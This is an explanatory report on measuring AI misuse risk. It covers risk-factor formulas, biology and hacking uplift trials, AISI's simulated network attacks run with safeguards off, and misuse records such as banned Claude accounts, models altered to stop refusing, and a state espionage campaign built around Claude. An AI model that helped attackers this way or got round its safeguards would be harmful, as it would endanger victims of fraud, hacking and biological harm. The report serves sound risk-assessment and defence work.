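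The success rate of a whole chain of steps can jump even if no single step is especially hard. If each of ten steps succeeds 80% of the time, the whole chain succeeds 11% of the time. If each succeeds 95% of the time, the chain succeeds 60% of the time. Reliability therefore matters a lot for agents that work alone. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) rates hacking skill by the length of the tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. A model with exactly that success rate would complete five such tasks in a row about a third of the time. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a June test on simulated company networks, found that AI systems could do many of the individual tasks but were still "far from reliable end-to-end attackers". Their results varied from run to run, and they struggled with long sequences. In July, OpenAI's agents got all the way into Hugging Face, although about 700 of them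 were working on it.

### Many cheap attempts

AI can increase the total harm from mass fraud just by letting a fraudster send more messages. A fraudster who finds 100 victims with a million messages has a success rate of 0.0001. If AI lets her send ten million messages that are no better, she finds 1,000 victims. Total harm is then ten times greater, although the harm to each victim is the same. If the extra nine million messages were only half as effective, because the best targets had already received one, she would still find 550 victims.

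Cheaper messages also make it profitable to target people who are less likely to fall for a scam. Suppose a scammer takes $200 from each victim and a message costs one cent. If one person in 10,000 falls for the scam, a million messages cost $10,000 and bring in $20,000. On a worse list of addresses, where only one person in 100,000 falls for it, a million messages would bring in $2,000, so the scammer leaves those people alone. If the price falls to a tenth of a cent, a million messages cost $1,000 and the worse list becomes profitable. As the scammer adds such lists, the average success rate falls but the number of victims rises.

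For crimes that rely on many attempts, the capability of the best available model may matter less than the price of one that is good enough. Harm could rise in a year when nobody released a more capable model, because existing models became cheaper to run. A better model would still help the criminal, since doubling the success rate doubles the number of victims for the same number of attempts.

Repeated attempts can get someone past a bottleneck. If a step works one time in ten, the chance that at least one of ten tries works is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, even though the model is no more skilled on the last try than on the first. Murray and colleagues suggest in their methodology paper that attackers could similarly overcome previously sufficient defences by attacking faster and more widely. The 65% figure assumes that failures take little time or money, that the tries don't all fail for the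 same reason, and that nobody notices them. A hacker may meet those conditions for a while, although *AgentCyberRange* found that AI systems tended to leave warning signs when defenders were active. The forger could paint ten pictures, but she would need to be able to tell which one would fool an expert.

### Nine cyberattacks in numbers

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, December 2025) applied the formula to nine kinds of cyberattack, ranging from fraudulent emails sent by amateurs to spying by the most capable states. For each kind, the researchers first estimated the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker, the damage and the chance of success at each necessary step in a world where attackers gained nothing from AI. They based these estimates on older incident data, and a security expert reviewed each scenario.

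To account for AI, the researchers needed to connect models' test scores with crime. They chose two collections of 40 hacking problems each, one from competitions and one from real flaws that companies had paid people to find. They then asked nine experts how likely a given kind of attacker would be to complete a given step if a model could solve a particular problem and all the easier ones. The experts answered, discussed their differences and answered again. The researchers kept a range for each estimate and combined the ranges by drawing values from them at random many times.

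That took eight weeks and about $10,000 for one scenario, ransomware against a small company. For the other eight scenarios, the team had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five different security experts, and one human expert checked its answers for implausible figures.

Estimated risk was higher with the AI of late 2025 than without it in seven of the nine scenarios. The risk from amateur email fraud rose most, because AI already helps collect information about people and write them personal messages. Estimated risk fell in the other two scenarios, ransomware against large companies and spying by top state hackers. One possible reason, given in the language model's written output, is that AI tools might get in the way of such skilled groups and sometimes mislead them. Part of the fall came from the method, since the language model often gave narrower ranges than the original estimates,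 which cut off the high values that pull up an average.

All four factors contributed to the increases, and none was the main cause across the scenarios. This limits the bottleneck argument, which concerns only the chance of success. Easier attempts also mattered less than the fraud example might suggest. Attempts per attacker were never the largest source of change, partly because more attacks require more equipment and raise the risk of arrest. Still, the total number of attacks rose most in amateur email fraud and in data theft by fairly unskilled criminals.

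Some of the reasoning supports the idea of sudden jumps. For sabotage of large infrastructure, the language model repeatedly wrote that current AI could not help much with the sophisticated part of the attack, but that a system able to solve every test problem probably could. This is weak evidence because it is a forecast, not an observation.

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions. Human experts and a language model both estimated one of the scenarios, and their results differed widely. Their figures for the chance of success were within 6% of each other on average, but the language model's figures for quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. The human experts also expected a much larger rise in total risk, sometimes more than ten times larger. The "seven of nine" result doesn't represent all cybercrime, because the team only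 chose scenarios in which they expected AI to help.

The study is also out of date on what AI can do. Its best systems solved 55% of the competition problems and 12.5% of the real flaws. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that hacking capability was doubling every eight months, and shortened the estimate to 4.7 months in February 2026. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend. It was unclear whether they marked a new trend or a single jump.

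### The ladder

The five probabilities are for one imaginary forger and would be different for someone else. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), illustrates this with a ladder and a gate. The gate is the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular person or group. The rungs of the ladder are the resources they can use to reach it, such as money, expertise, materials and accomplices. Everyone starts with some rungs, and AI can add missing ones. A higher gate means a more difficult project, but not necessarily a more harmful one.

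In the forgery example, a trained painter may already succeed at the painting half the time. Her overall chance of success is 0.09, and the painting machine doesn't raise it. A beginner who knows no buyers has no chance of selling, so the machine doesn't help him either. The people who gain most can already manage every step except the one AI supplies. How much a new model adds to the danger depends on how many such people there are and how many of them want to do harm, which no test of the model can show.

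CSIS notes that AI can explain uranium enrichment to anybody but does not supply centrifuges or uranium. In biology, researchers recently used AI to design thousands of possible genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, made and tested nearly 300, and got 16 working viruses. They needed specialist knowledge, specially adapted models and a great deal of laboratory work. CSIS concludes that this kind of AI helps a well-equipped laboratory or an insider more than a novice. Hacking is the exception because it happens entirely on computers, and CSIS thinks an AI system can sometimes complete most of the steps by itself.

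A useful test has to account for the steps between a model's capability and harm. CSIS wants testers to name the harm, the person who might cause it and the steps that person can already complete, and then to report which bottleneck the model weakens and which obstacles remain. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, likewise advises AI companies to look for the bottlenecks where AI would help an attacker most.

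### How likely is misuse?

The number of attackers is the hardest part of the formula to estimate, because it depends on what people want as well as on what a model can do. In *The PPOu Framework*, Goldstein and Sastry (2024) propose three questions, asked in order, for judging whether people will use a system for a given harmful purpose: whether the system can do it at all (plausibility), how well it does it (performance), and whether people use it that way (observed use).

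Testing plausibility usually means asking experts to try to make the system do something harmful. A single success shows that the harm is plausible, but failure doesn't rule it out, because the experts may not have tried the right thing. In one experiment, putting "Take a deep breath" before a request improved a model's performance, so a tester who gives up early can miss a real ability.

Performance includes reliability, cost and, above all, comparison with other tools. In 2023, students at MIT got a chatbot to suggest four potential pandemic pathogens, which drew policymakers' attention. Goldstein and Sastry point out that the exercise didn't test whether the students would have done as well with Google, so it gave only one of the two figures in the formula for marginal risk. They also describe a more useful comparison, in which researchers sent 7,132 American state legislators letters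 from supposed constituents, some written by people and some by AI. Legislators answered the AI letters only a few percent less often. Someone faking public opinion could therefore use AI to produce letters far more cheaply with very little loss of quality.

Observed use is the only direct evidence of how many people try to misuse AI, and it can correct bad guesses. In the 1980s, American officials feared that publishing encryption code would help the Soviet Union break into US networks. The problem that emerged instead was criminals using encryption to hide. But people conceal misuse, and the cases investigators find may differ from those they miss. And people who ignored one generation of AI tools may start using the next.

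### What the formula leaves out

SaferAI's calculations assume that defences stay the same while attackers improve, but defenders get AI too. If art experts used it to catch half of the fakes that would otherwise have passed, the forgers with a painting machine would succeed nine times a year instead of 18, still more than the original 3.6. Whether defenders keep up depends on who adopts the tools first, and SaferAI expects small infrastructure operators to be slower to adopt them than their attackers. *A Mythos moment?* (2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, says that AI strengthens both sides but that costs may favour attackers.

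The factors also affect one another. In the discussion under *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a critic named Fabien argued that the number of attacks would rise sharply if attacks became very profitable, and that victims who lost too much money would spend more on defence. The formula misses both effects because it treats the number of attackers and the damage as independent. He thought it would be better to describe the AI system to experts and ask them directly how much damage to expect.

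The researchers replied that experts find narrow questions easier, and that a total alone doesn't show where the risk comes from. They admitted they did not know whether this advantage of narrow questions remains once the answers are multiplied together. Fabien answered that if experts agree on every narrow question but not on the total, they must disagree with the formula, and asking the narrow questions hides that disagreement. He has a point about estimating the size of the risk, but the formula is better at showing which step to defend or which fact would change the estimate.

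The answer can also be wrong if the steps depend on each other. Suppose writing the ownership history and persuading a buyer both require the same skill at lying. A forger who manages the first will almost certainly manage the second, so the second 0.5 should be close to 1 and her overall chance is nearly 0.036, twice the original figure. Murray and colleagues partly address this by asking for the chance of each step given success at the previous one. But they still treat every step as either a success or a failure, which leaves out cases such as a burglar who gets in but leaves a fingerprint that matters later.

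Multiplying the factors also means that if any one of them is zero, the whole risk is zero. Sienicki and Sienicki warn against assuming this without a reason, because there may be another way to do the same harm. For example, a forger who can't paint might steal a painting instead.

The formula also leaves out safeguards, because Murray and colleagues assume that attackers have full use of the AI system. To include safeguards, one would multiply by the chance that an attacker gets past them. The researchers thought this unnecessary for now, since determined people could still get around the safeguards on leading models.

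Finally, an average can make very different dangers look the same. Ten thefts of $1 million every year and one $10 billion disaster every thousand years both have an expected cost of $10 million a year. A bank could budget that amount for the thefts, but it would not be prepared for the disaster. Murray and colleagues say that experts struggle to estimate such rare events, and that some decision-makers would rather know the chance of losses above a certain size.

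## Do people achieve more dangerous things with a better model?

SaferAI's researchers had to ask experts to estimate how much AI improves an attacker's chances at each step. Uplift trials try to measure that improvement. Nobody can ethically run such a trial on a real weapon, so participants work on harmless or contained exercises that call for similar skills. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) warns that results on a stand-in task do not always predict results on the real one.

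These trials compare AI with no AI. To find out whether a better model lets people do more, researchers also need to compare an older model with a newer one on the same tasks. They have seldom done that with human participants, partly because AI companies release models faster than researchers can run trials. Four models came out while the largest biology trial was under way, according to METR (2026), a research non-profit whose staff helped run it.

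### Eight weeks in a laboratory

By early 2025, OpenAI's model o3 was better than 94% of expert virologists at answering troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialities. It was unclear whether a beginner with such a model could do the laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested this between June and August 2025 in a laboratory run for the purpose by Active Site, a research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026).

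The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use AI as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. Over 39 four-hour sessions, everyone worked alone on five tasks that together imitate the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the techniques or told them which materials to choose. The AI group could use leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the filters that screen for dangerous requests switched off. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

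The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 with AI did so (5.2%), and five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The P-value was 0.759, which means that if AI made no difference, a result at least this favourable to AI would occur by chance about three times in four.

The trial found no sign that AI helped more beginners finish, but this is weak evidence that AI doesn't help. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, and in a separate survey biologists and skilled forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. The tasks turned out to be much harder, and with only nine finishers in total, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting even a doubling of the odds of success (successes divided by failures).

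AI did seem to help with parts of the work. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and the AI group did so about six days sooner. The difference in success rates fell just short of statistical significance (P = 0.059), but it was significant among the 128 people who attended nearly every session. When the researchers split four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group was ahead on 21.

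After seeing how few people had finished the tasks, Hong and colleagues pooled all five in a statistical model. They estimated that people were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed on a typical task with AI, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI probably helped a little and may have more than doubled success, but a fivefold gain looks very unlikely. For the three core tasks together, the estimate was 1.3 times. If 6.6 in 100 beginners finish with the internet alone, about two more in 100 would finish with AI.

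The exercise was easier than a real project in some ways. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, and they did not have to join the tasks into one continuous project. But they had only eight weeks and could not study the subject at home or ask anyone for help. METR suggests that trials like this may understate what AI can do for people who learn to use it well, and notes that 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture to the model. However, people who used AI more, or uploaded more pictures, did no better than the others in the cell-growing task, which weakens that explanation.

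The trial still led several people to lower their estimates of the risk, according to METR, and its result surprised most of the experts. METR also explains that trials of this size are rare because they take so much money and time. This one cost $1.9 million and occupied a team of four for more than a year. METR would like to see one every six months.

### The same kind of question at a keyboard

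Results look very different when the work stays on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology questions relevant to biosecurity. Scale AI, which tests AI systems, and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, ran the study. Ten participants without a science background alternated between working with AI and working with the internet alone over two months. The other 47 had scientific or technical training and could program, and each typically did one long task, either with AI or with the internet alone. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

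In the study, AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, roughly 3.4 times, though they still got more than four in five answers wrong. The study's headline result, that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate, overstates this gain because it is a ratio of odds (right answers divided by wrong ones), which rose from 0.05 to 0.21. The effect is still large, and even the low end of the ratio's 95% range, 2.63, is well above 1, which would mean no effect.

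In a test of practical virology, novices with AI scored 27.7% and experts without it scored 22.2%. If the novices took longer, this comparison overstates their ability relative to the experts, who had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. Zhang and colleagues found no benefit from AI in one of the eight sets, a long virology problem on which the AI group scored 53.4% and the internet group 58.2%. They suspect this was because they gave every participant the key published paper, which left the AI little to find. They also accidentally left out part of the instructions for this problem, so the result is weak evidence. But if their suspicion is right, some of AI's benefit on the other sets came from finding the right source, which a patient person can also do.

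AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) gives a similar result for written plans. Non-experts using AI had 4.7 times the odds (range 2.8 to 7.9) of writing a feasible plan for recovering a virus, compared with non-experts who had only the internet. AISI checked some of the scored plans in a laboratory.

AISI has also given a more worrying account of practical work. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, its internal studies found that novices with access to AI "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" ("wet lab" means hands-on work with liquids and living material). AISI said it aimed to release more of these results later. Until it does, they are hard to compare with Active Site's, because measuring uplift also requires knowing how well novices do without AI. In Active Site's study, more than half of the internet group managed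 to grow cells, which the researchers had expected beginners to find difficult.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a September 2026 review, concludes from the two large trials that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work. It adds that uplift may depend on the user's existing knowledge, since an expert in a neighbouring field could use AI to fill a gap. Trials of beginners can't show this. METR wants trials of expert teams to begin, though such teams are harder to recruit and success is harder to define when the work is new.

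### Why the scores did not carry over

Models that beat virologists on written questions gave beginners little help with lab work. One explanation is that the tests suit experts, who write the questions in technical language. A beginner may not know what to ask, notice a wrong answer or think of a useful follow-up. Hong and colleagues found some support for this. Members of the AI group sent an average of 23 prompts a day, yet both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Between the second and eighth weeks, the AI group became less convinced that AI was helping them, while the internet group became more convinced that it would have helped.

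Vaccaro and colleagues argue that every uplift trial should include a group in which the AI works alone, because this shows how much of the model's ability reaches the user. Zhang and colleagues made that comparison and found that much of the ability did not reach users. On a set of molecular biology questions, AI alone scored 49.2%, while novices using AI scored 25.3%. Many of the novices checked the models' answers against other sources, but those who deferred more to the models tended to do better. However, novices with AI outscored the best model alone, 27.8% to 21.1%, on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields.

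Another explanation is that the models gave bad advice. SecureBio and RAND, an American research institute, reviewed the Active Site participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examined one step that involved no laboratory work, in which participants had to decide which components from a list would fit together, and by which method. A language model ought to be useful for this sort of problem.

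Of the 77 people in the AI group, 60 requested materials and 12 completed the task. Rodriguez and colleagues counted what these 60 used in their last attempt. Twenty-seven had the wrong combination of components and another four had the right components but the wrong method, which left 29 with a design that could have worked. The original analysis had counted 56 people as having asked for the right materials, which made it look as if most had failed because they lacked practical skill. But many of the 56 had asked for several components, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones.

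This makes the practical part look easier. Twelve successes out of 56 is 21%, but 12 out of the 29 people with a workable design is 41%. If all 60 had started with a workable design and succeeded at that rate, about 25 would have completed this task, twice as many as did. That estimate is probably too high, because people who chose the right design may also have been more careful in the laboratory. This is also only one of the three core tasks, so the number finishing all three need not have doubled.

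Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and handle badly worded questions much better. They think a new trial could find greater uplift. That is plausible but untested, because novices have not yet attempted the same tasks with a 2026 model. A model that answers an old question correctly when a researcher replays it may not help a novice who asks a different question, asks it at the wrong moment, or has had a mishap such as a spill.

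### Does skill have to come from practice?

The reanalysis bears on an older dispute about tacit knowledge, the skill people learn through practice and can't easily write down. A baker can tell by touch when to stop kneading, and reading about it doesn't help much. Zhang and colleagues, citing *Barriers to Bioweapons*, a 2014 book by Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, count specialised expertise and tacit knowledge among the most important historical barriers to biological weapons. If the barrier is the need for practice, a more capable chatbot should make little difference, because it still supplies only words. Hong and colleagues partly agree, suggesting that participants valued YouTube because a video can demonstrate how to keep something sterile or what healthy cells look like.

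The opposing case comes from SecureBio. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, say that the term covers skills of very different difficulty. They arrange them by how long they take to learn:

| Skill | Time to learn |
|---|---|
| Basic manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Following a whole procedure in order | Weeks to months |
| Adjusting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years |
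| Diagnosing a failure nobody has documented | Years |

Jia and colleagues accept that the last kind of skill is a real obstacle for a novice. But they argue that some dangerous projects may need only the easier kinds, which are common. American universities awarded 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedical science in 2022, and about 7,500 students a year, some still at school, enter an international competition in engineering living things. They conclude that people who work on biosecurity rely too much on would-be attackers being inexperienced.

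These numbers show that ordinary people can learn laboratory skills, but most of them learned with teachers. The Active Site trial is better evidence about people working alone, and its results partly support both sides. Even without AI, novices grew cells much more often than the researchers expected, although many people had thought of this as a skill learned from a mentor. Yet 17 of the 29 people with a workable design failed at the practical part despite unlimited attempts, though some may have run out of time.

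Much of the disagreement may be about time. Eight weeks is long enough to learn the easier skills in the table but not the others, so the trial doesn't show what a determined person would manage in two years. It also provides little evidence about knowledge shared within a team, which Jia and colleagues list as a separate kind, because everyone worked alone. The reanalysis does weaken one argument for the barrier. People had cited the failures in this trial as proof that hands-on skill was decisive, but at least 31 of the 60 people who requested materials had gone wrong before hands-on skill could make much difference.

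### Hacking with a chatbot, then with an agent

In the first large trial of hacking with AI, capable models mostly didn't make up for users' inexperience, even though hacking doesn't require manual skill, which should make this easier. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026) reports the trial, which RAND ran for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026. The 157 participants ranged from novices to technical people, some with a background in cybersecurity. Half of them could use chatbots, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. All of them attempted three increasingly difficult chains of practice attacks on computers set up for the purpose.

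Consistent with the bottleneck argument, participants with AI did not complete significantly more of the chains than those without it, and almost nobody in either group completed the harder ones. On the easiest chain, the completion rate was 18 percentage points higher with AI among novices and 5 points higher among technical participants. Novices who finished did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster, but these differences were also not statistically significant.

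AI helped novices mostly at the start, by giving them some basic skills or the motivation to keep going. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift. Safeguards also hindered participants. Half of those with AI were refused at least once, and 40% of those refused had to ask at least three more times.

RAND then tried the same challenges with newer models. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, used Claude Code, a program that lets a model run commands on a computer by itself, with two of Anthropic's models, Sonnet and Opus 4.6. The agents solved each challenge in under an hour, whereas participants in the trial had up to eight hours. Solving all the challenges cost less than $20 in total. The researchers gave the agents simple instructions that contained no real knowledge of hacking, and stepped in only to deal with frozen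 processes.

This comparison is the closest so far to an experiment that varies only AI capability. The challenges stayed the same while the AI improved, so a change in their difficulty can't explain the result. In most other comparisons, the newer model also gets a newer test. The result is strong evidence that a few months of AI progress turned tasks that had defeated nearly everyone in the trial into cheap and routine ones.

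But the retest changed more than the AI. Most importantly, no novices took part. Sperisen and colleagues infer that anyone who can install Claude Code could now do this, and their simple instructions support that, but the person typing them was a researcher who knew what success looked like. Some novices might give up during installation, or not notice that a process had frozen. A second trial with 157 new people would settle whether novices can do it, and should be easier to run than the first because the challenges already exist.

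Some of the improvement may have come from the software around the model, because the switch from a chatbot to an agent let the model try something, read the result and try again without waiting for its user. According to AISI's trends report, the best outside software in late 2024 raised the average success rate on a programming test by almost 40% over the best model with only basic tools. The cause of the improvement makes no difference to victims, because criminals can get the agent as easily as the model, but it matters for anyone who uses the retest to predict what the next model will do.

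The practice computers also had no one defending them. Sperisen and colleagues say that such tests may soon be too easy to be useful, and that they leave out the help AI gives to defenders. They also noticed one model using progress that a different model had already made on the same target. This saved time and money, and made at least one run easier than it would have been from a clean start.

### How fast hacking ability is growing

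As the previous section mentioned, AISI's estimate of the doubling time for hacking ability fell from eight months to 4.7 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains how AISI measures this ability. AISI estimates how long each of its hacking exercises would take a human expert. A model's "time horizon" is the length of exercise it can complete 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

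If ability doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2 to the power of 12/*d* in a year. That is about 2.8 times if it doubles every eight months, and about 5.9 times if it doubles every 4.7 months. A year after a model with a 16-minute horizon, its successor would have a horizon of 45 minutes at the slower rate and 94 minutes at the faster one.

Other researchers have found similar rates with different exercises. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the AI safety firm Lyptus Research timed ten professional security experts and estimated that AI hacking ability had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024. AISI notes that METR's doubling time for software engineering in general is about 4.2 months. AISI's own estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is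 left out of the calculation.

These decimals overstate the precision of the timings. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of its exercises and relied on expert guesses for the rest. Only six exercises take eight hours or more, and Claude Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so its true horizon could be anywhere above the top of the scale. AISI also limits how much computing a model may use on each exercise, which keeps comparisons over time fair but understates what a well-funded attacker could get from a model.

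A longer horizon doesn't necessarily lead to more harm, because it may not remove a bottleneck. And the exercises are self-contained puzzles, so a model that does well on them still has to combine those skills in a real network.

### One test, several models

AISI's simulated company networks come closer to that. They also allow several models to be compared on the same attack, which human trials have mostly not done. In a 32-step exercise in April 2026, AISI found that Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models in RAND's retest, completed 16 steps on average. Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 and completed all 32 in three of ten attempts. A later version of Mythos Preview completed all 32 in six of ten.

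OpenAI's models improved more sharply. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) describes a harder network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Irregular, which tests models for their developers, had already compared GPT-5.6 Sol with its successor on several other sets of problems. The table shows AISI's results beside those from Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. The number of runs comes from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

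| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Real software and hardware, easy problems | 14% | 63% |
| The same, medium | 15% | 30% |
| The same, hard | 17% | 39% |
| The same, hardest ("elite") | 0 | 0 |
| Complete attack scenarios, average | 27% | 59% |
| AISI's Zero Energy network | No successes | 11 of 11 completed runs |

The newer model was better almost everywhere, but by very different amounts. On the real software and hardware, the success rate roughly doubled for medium and hard problems and more than quadrupled for easy ones, while the elite problems remained unsolved. On Zero Energy, the model went from no successes to complete success in one generation. The forger's chain in the previous section would lead us to expect this kind of jump.

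The next model made the attack faster and cheaper. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). An attacker could make about 2.5 times as many attempts with the newer model on the same budget, a difference that success rates would not show if both models succeeded every time.

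AISI lists many reasons for caution. It had switched off the models' safeguards. Security software was running, but no human or AI team was watching for intruders. The network was small, and all of it was on site, which is now rare in real companies. A mistake in the set-up put the models further inside the network than AISI intended, although they had no passwords. AISI plans to correct this and to test models starting from both outside and inside the network.

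Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh, of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, who says the results don't prove that AI "can reliably compromise any hardened organization today" and aren't evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. But he adds that the simulated network may be better protected than many real ones.

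Zero Energy leaves open whether people achieve more dangerous things with a better model, because AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker. A person could help by judging which target is worth attacking, or could slow the model down, as the novices in the biology study seem to have done. Since the models finished without help, a novice who left them alone might do as well as an expert, if the novice could get a version without safeguards.

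## What misuse is on record, and how capable were the tools?

Much of the misuse on record involves tasks that a free model could already do in 2023, such as faking a photograph or writing a plausible message. Most people who harm others with AI have not needed models nearly as capable as those that broke into AISI's simulated company. In hacking, however, the recorded cases have become more serious as the tools improved, although the evidence comes mostly from companies describing their own users.

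### Faked pictures, fraud and propaganda

In *Generative AI Misuse* (2024), Marchal, Xu and colleagues, most of them at Google, classified about 200 press reports of misuse from January 2023 to March 2024. In most cases, people used features that were open to anyone and took little technical skill. Faking a real person's face or voice was among the most common tactics. But press reports are skewed towards harms that people notice, so a newspaper is more likely to hear about a fake video of a politician than about a scammer who used a chatbot to correct spelling.

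People who make sexual images of children with AI prefer open-weight models, according to the computer scientist Stephen Casper. In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper (2025) explains that these models run on the user's own computer, where no company can see how they are used or step in. For this purpose, a weaker model that nobody monitors is more useful than a stronger one behind a company's filters. Casper found about 7,000 models on Hugging Face that users had altered to stop them refusing requests. By October 2026 he put the number at 15,000, in an interview for the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026). These figures don't measure crimes, and some people download such models for harmless reasons.

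A fake can also do harm without being convincing. Pupils who harass classmates with fake nude pictures can hurt them even if everybody knows an app made the images. Better image models did not create this kind of harassment, which would continue with worse ones. The EU banned "nudification" apps, which make such images, from December 2026.

Mass-produced text shows the same pattern. Google's threat researchers now have high confidence that people who run influence campaigns routinely use language models, according to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026). In August 2026 they investigated a platform that automated whole campaigns on regional politics in Europe and the Middle East. Its operators prompted models to copy local slang and to add "intentional typos to avoid sounding like an automated tool". Separately, a contractor was building a system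 to run more than 100,000 accounts, and planned to sell it to its own government and to foreign clients. The investment went into systems for publishing the posts, which a chatbot from 2023 could have written.

CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* expects AI to help terrorists most with propaganda, because it makes persuasive text, pictures and video cheap to produce. The report predicts that AI's overall effect on terrorism will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary".

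North Korea also commits employment fraud by placing workers in Western companies under false identities. Google's researchers found that these workers use language models to write CVs and to sound authentic in interviews. As in the earlier fraud calculation, price and volume probably matter more here than how capable the model is.

It is harder to say whether low-skill misuse still makes up most of the total. Company reports published since 2024 cover selected striking cases and aren't meant to count all of them, so they can't show whether the low-skill share has changed. They do show that low-skill misuse has continued alongside more advanced kinds. War on the Rocks (2026) predicts that free open models will drive many of the harms that don't threaten humanity's existence, because these models are highly effective, though weaker than the best ones, and get less scrutiny.

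### A year of banned accounts

Hacking requires a more capable model. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. It compared each user's requests to Claude against MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques.

Most of these people used Claude to prepare for attacks. In 560 accounts (67.3%), they used it to help write malware. In only 54 (6.5%) did they use it to help move between computers inside a network they had broken into, which is harder because attackers have to react to what they find there.

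Guru and colleagues gave every account a risk score from 0 to 100 that adds up how threatening the user appears to be, how much the model contributed, and how much damage resulted or could have resulted. The share of accounts that scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second. Between the two periods, use of AI to find valid accounts inside a victim's network rose 8.9%, while its use for phishing, the fake messages that trick people into letting an attacker in, fell 8.6%, according to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026).

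The rise fits the idea that better models make users more dangerous, but it partly results from how Anthropic built the score. The score counts the model's contribution, so the same criminal with the same plans will score higher when he switches to a better model. Guru and colleagues also say improved detection may explain some of the increase.

The score adds its parts, whereas SaferAI's formula multiplies them, so someone who has built working malware but never used it can still get a high score. Guru and colleagues chose to add the parts so that the score would flag such people early, and they warn that it doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed. The jump from a third to more than half is therefore good evidence that the people who abused Claude were using it for riskier work, but much weaker evidence that more victims lost money or data.

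The study's most surprising result is that Anthropic's least skilled users employed about 16 techniques on average, while the most skilled employed about 20. Five years ago, according to Guru and colleagues, using 16 might have suggested a mature, well-funded operation. A user's technical skill was also only weakly correlated with the rest of his risk score (0.28, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Claude seems to have supplied knowledge that the users lacked, much as AI adds missing rungs to the ladder in CSIS's illustration. But the researchers picked only accounts with enough activity to analyse, so beginners who gave up after two confused questions would probably not appear. RAND's trial for AISI did include people like that, and few of them made much progress.

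Guru and colleagues describe only one case as reaching the maximum score of 100, the Chinese state-sponsored espionage campaign of 2025. Its operators used 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts. They stood out because they were a well-resourced group that built software around Claude, which let it carry out successive stages of an attack, choosing its next steps and returning to them only at a few key moments. Other abusers had access to the same family of models, so what a model can do for a criminal depends partly on engineering that tests of the model alone would not measure.

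### Faster attacks with familiar methods

Google's reports on attackers show a similar progression. In early 2025, state-backed groups mainly used chatbots to save time on tasks such as fixing code or drafting messages in foreign languages. They had little success in getting past safeguards or gaining new offensive abilities, according to Google's *AI risk and resilience*. In November 2025, Google (2025) described experiments with malware that used AI to rewrite itself during an attack. In May 2026, the company announced the first case in which it believed an attacker had used AI to develop a way of exploiting a flaw unknown to the software's makers. The attacker planned to use the exploit widely, but Google may have prevented this by finding it first, according to its *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses*.

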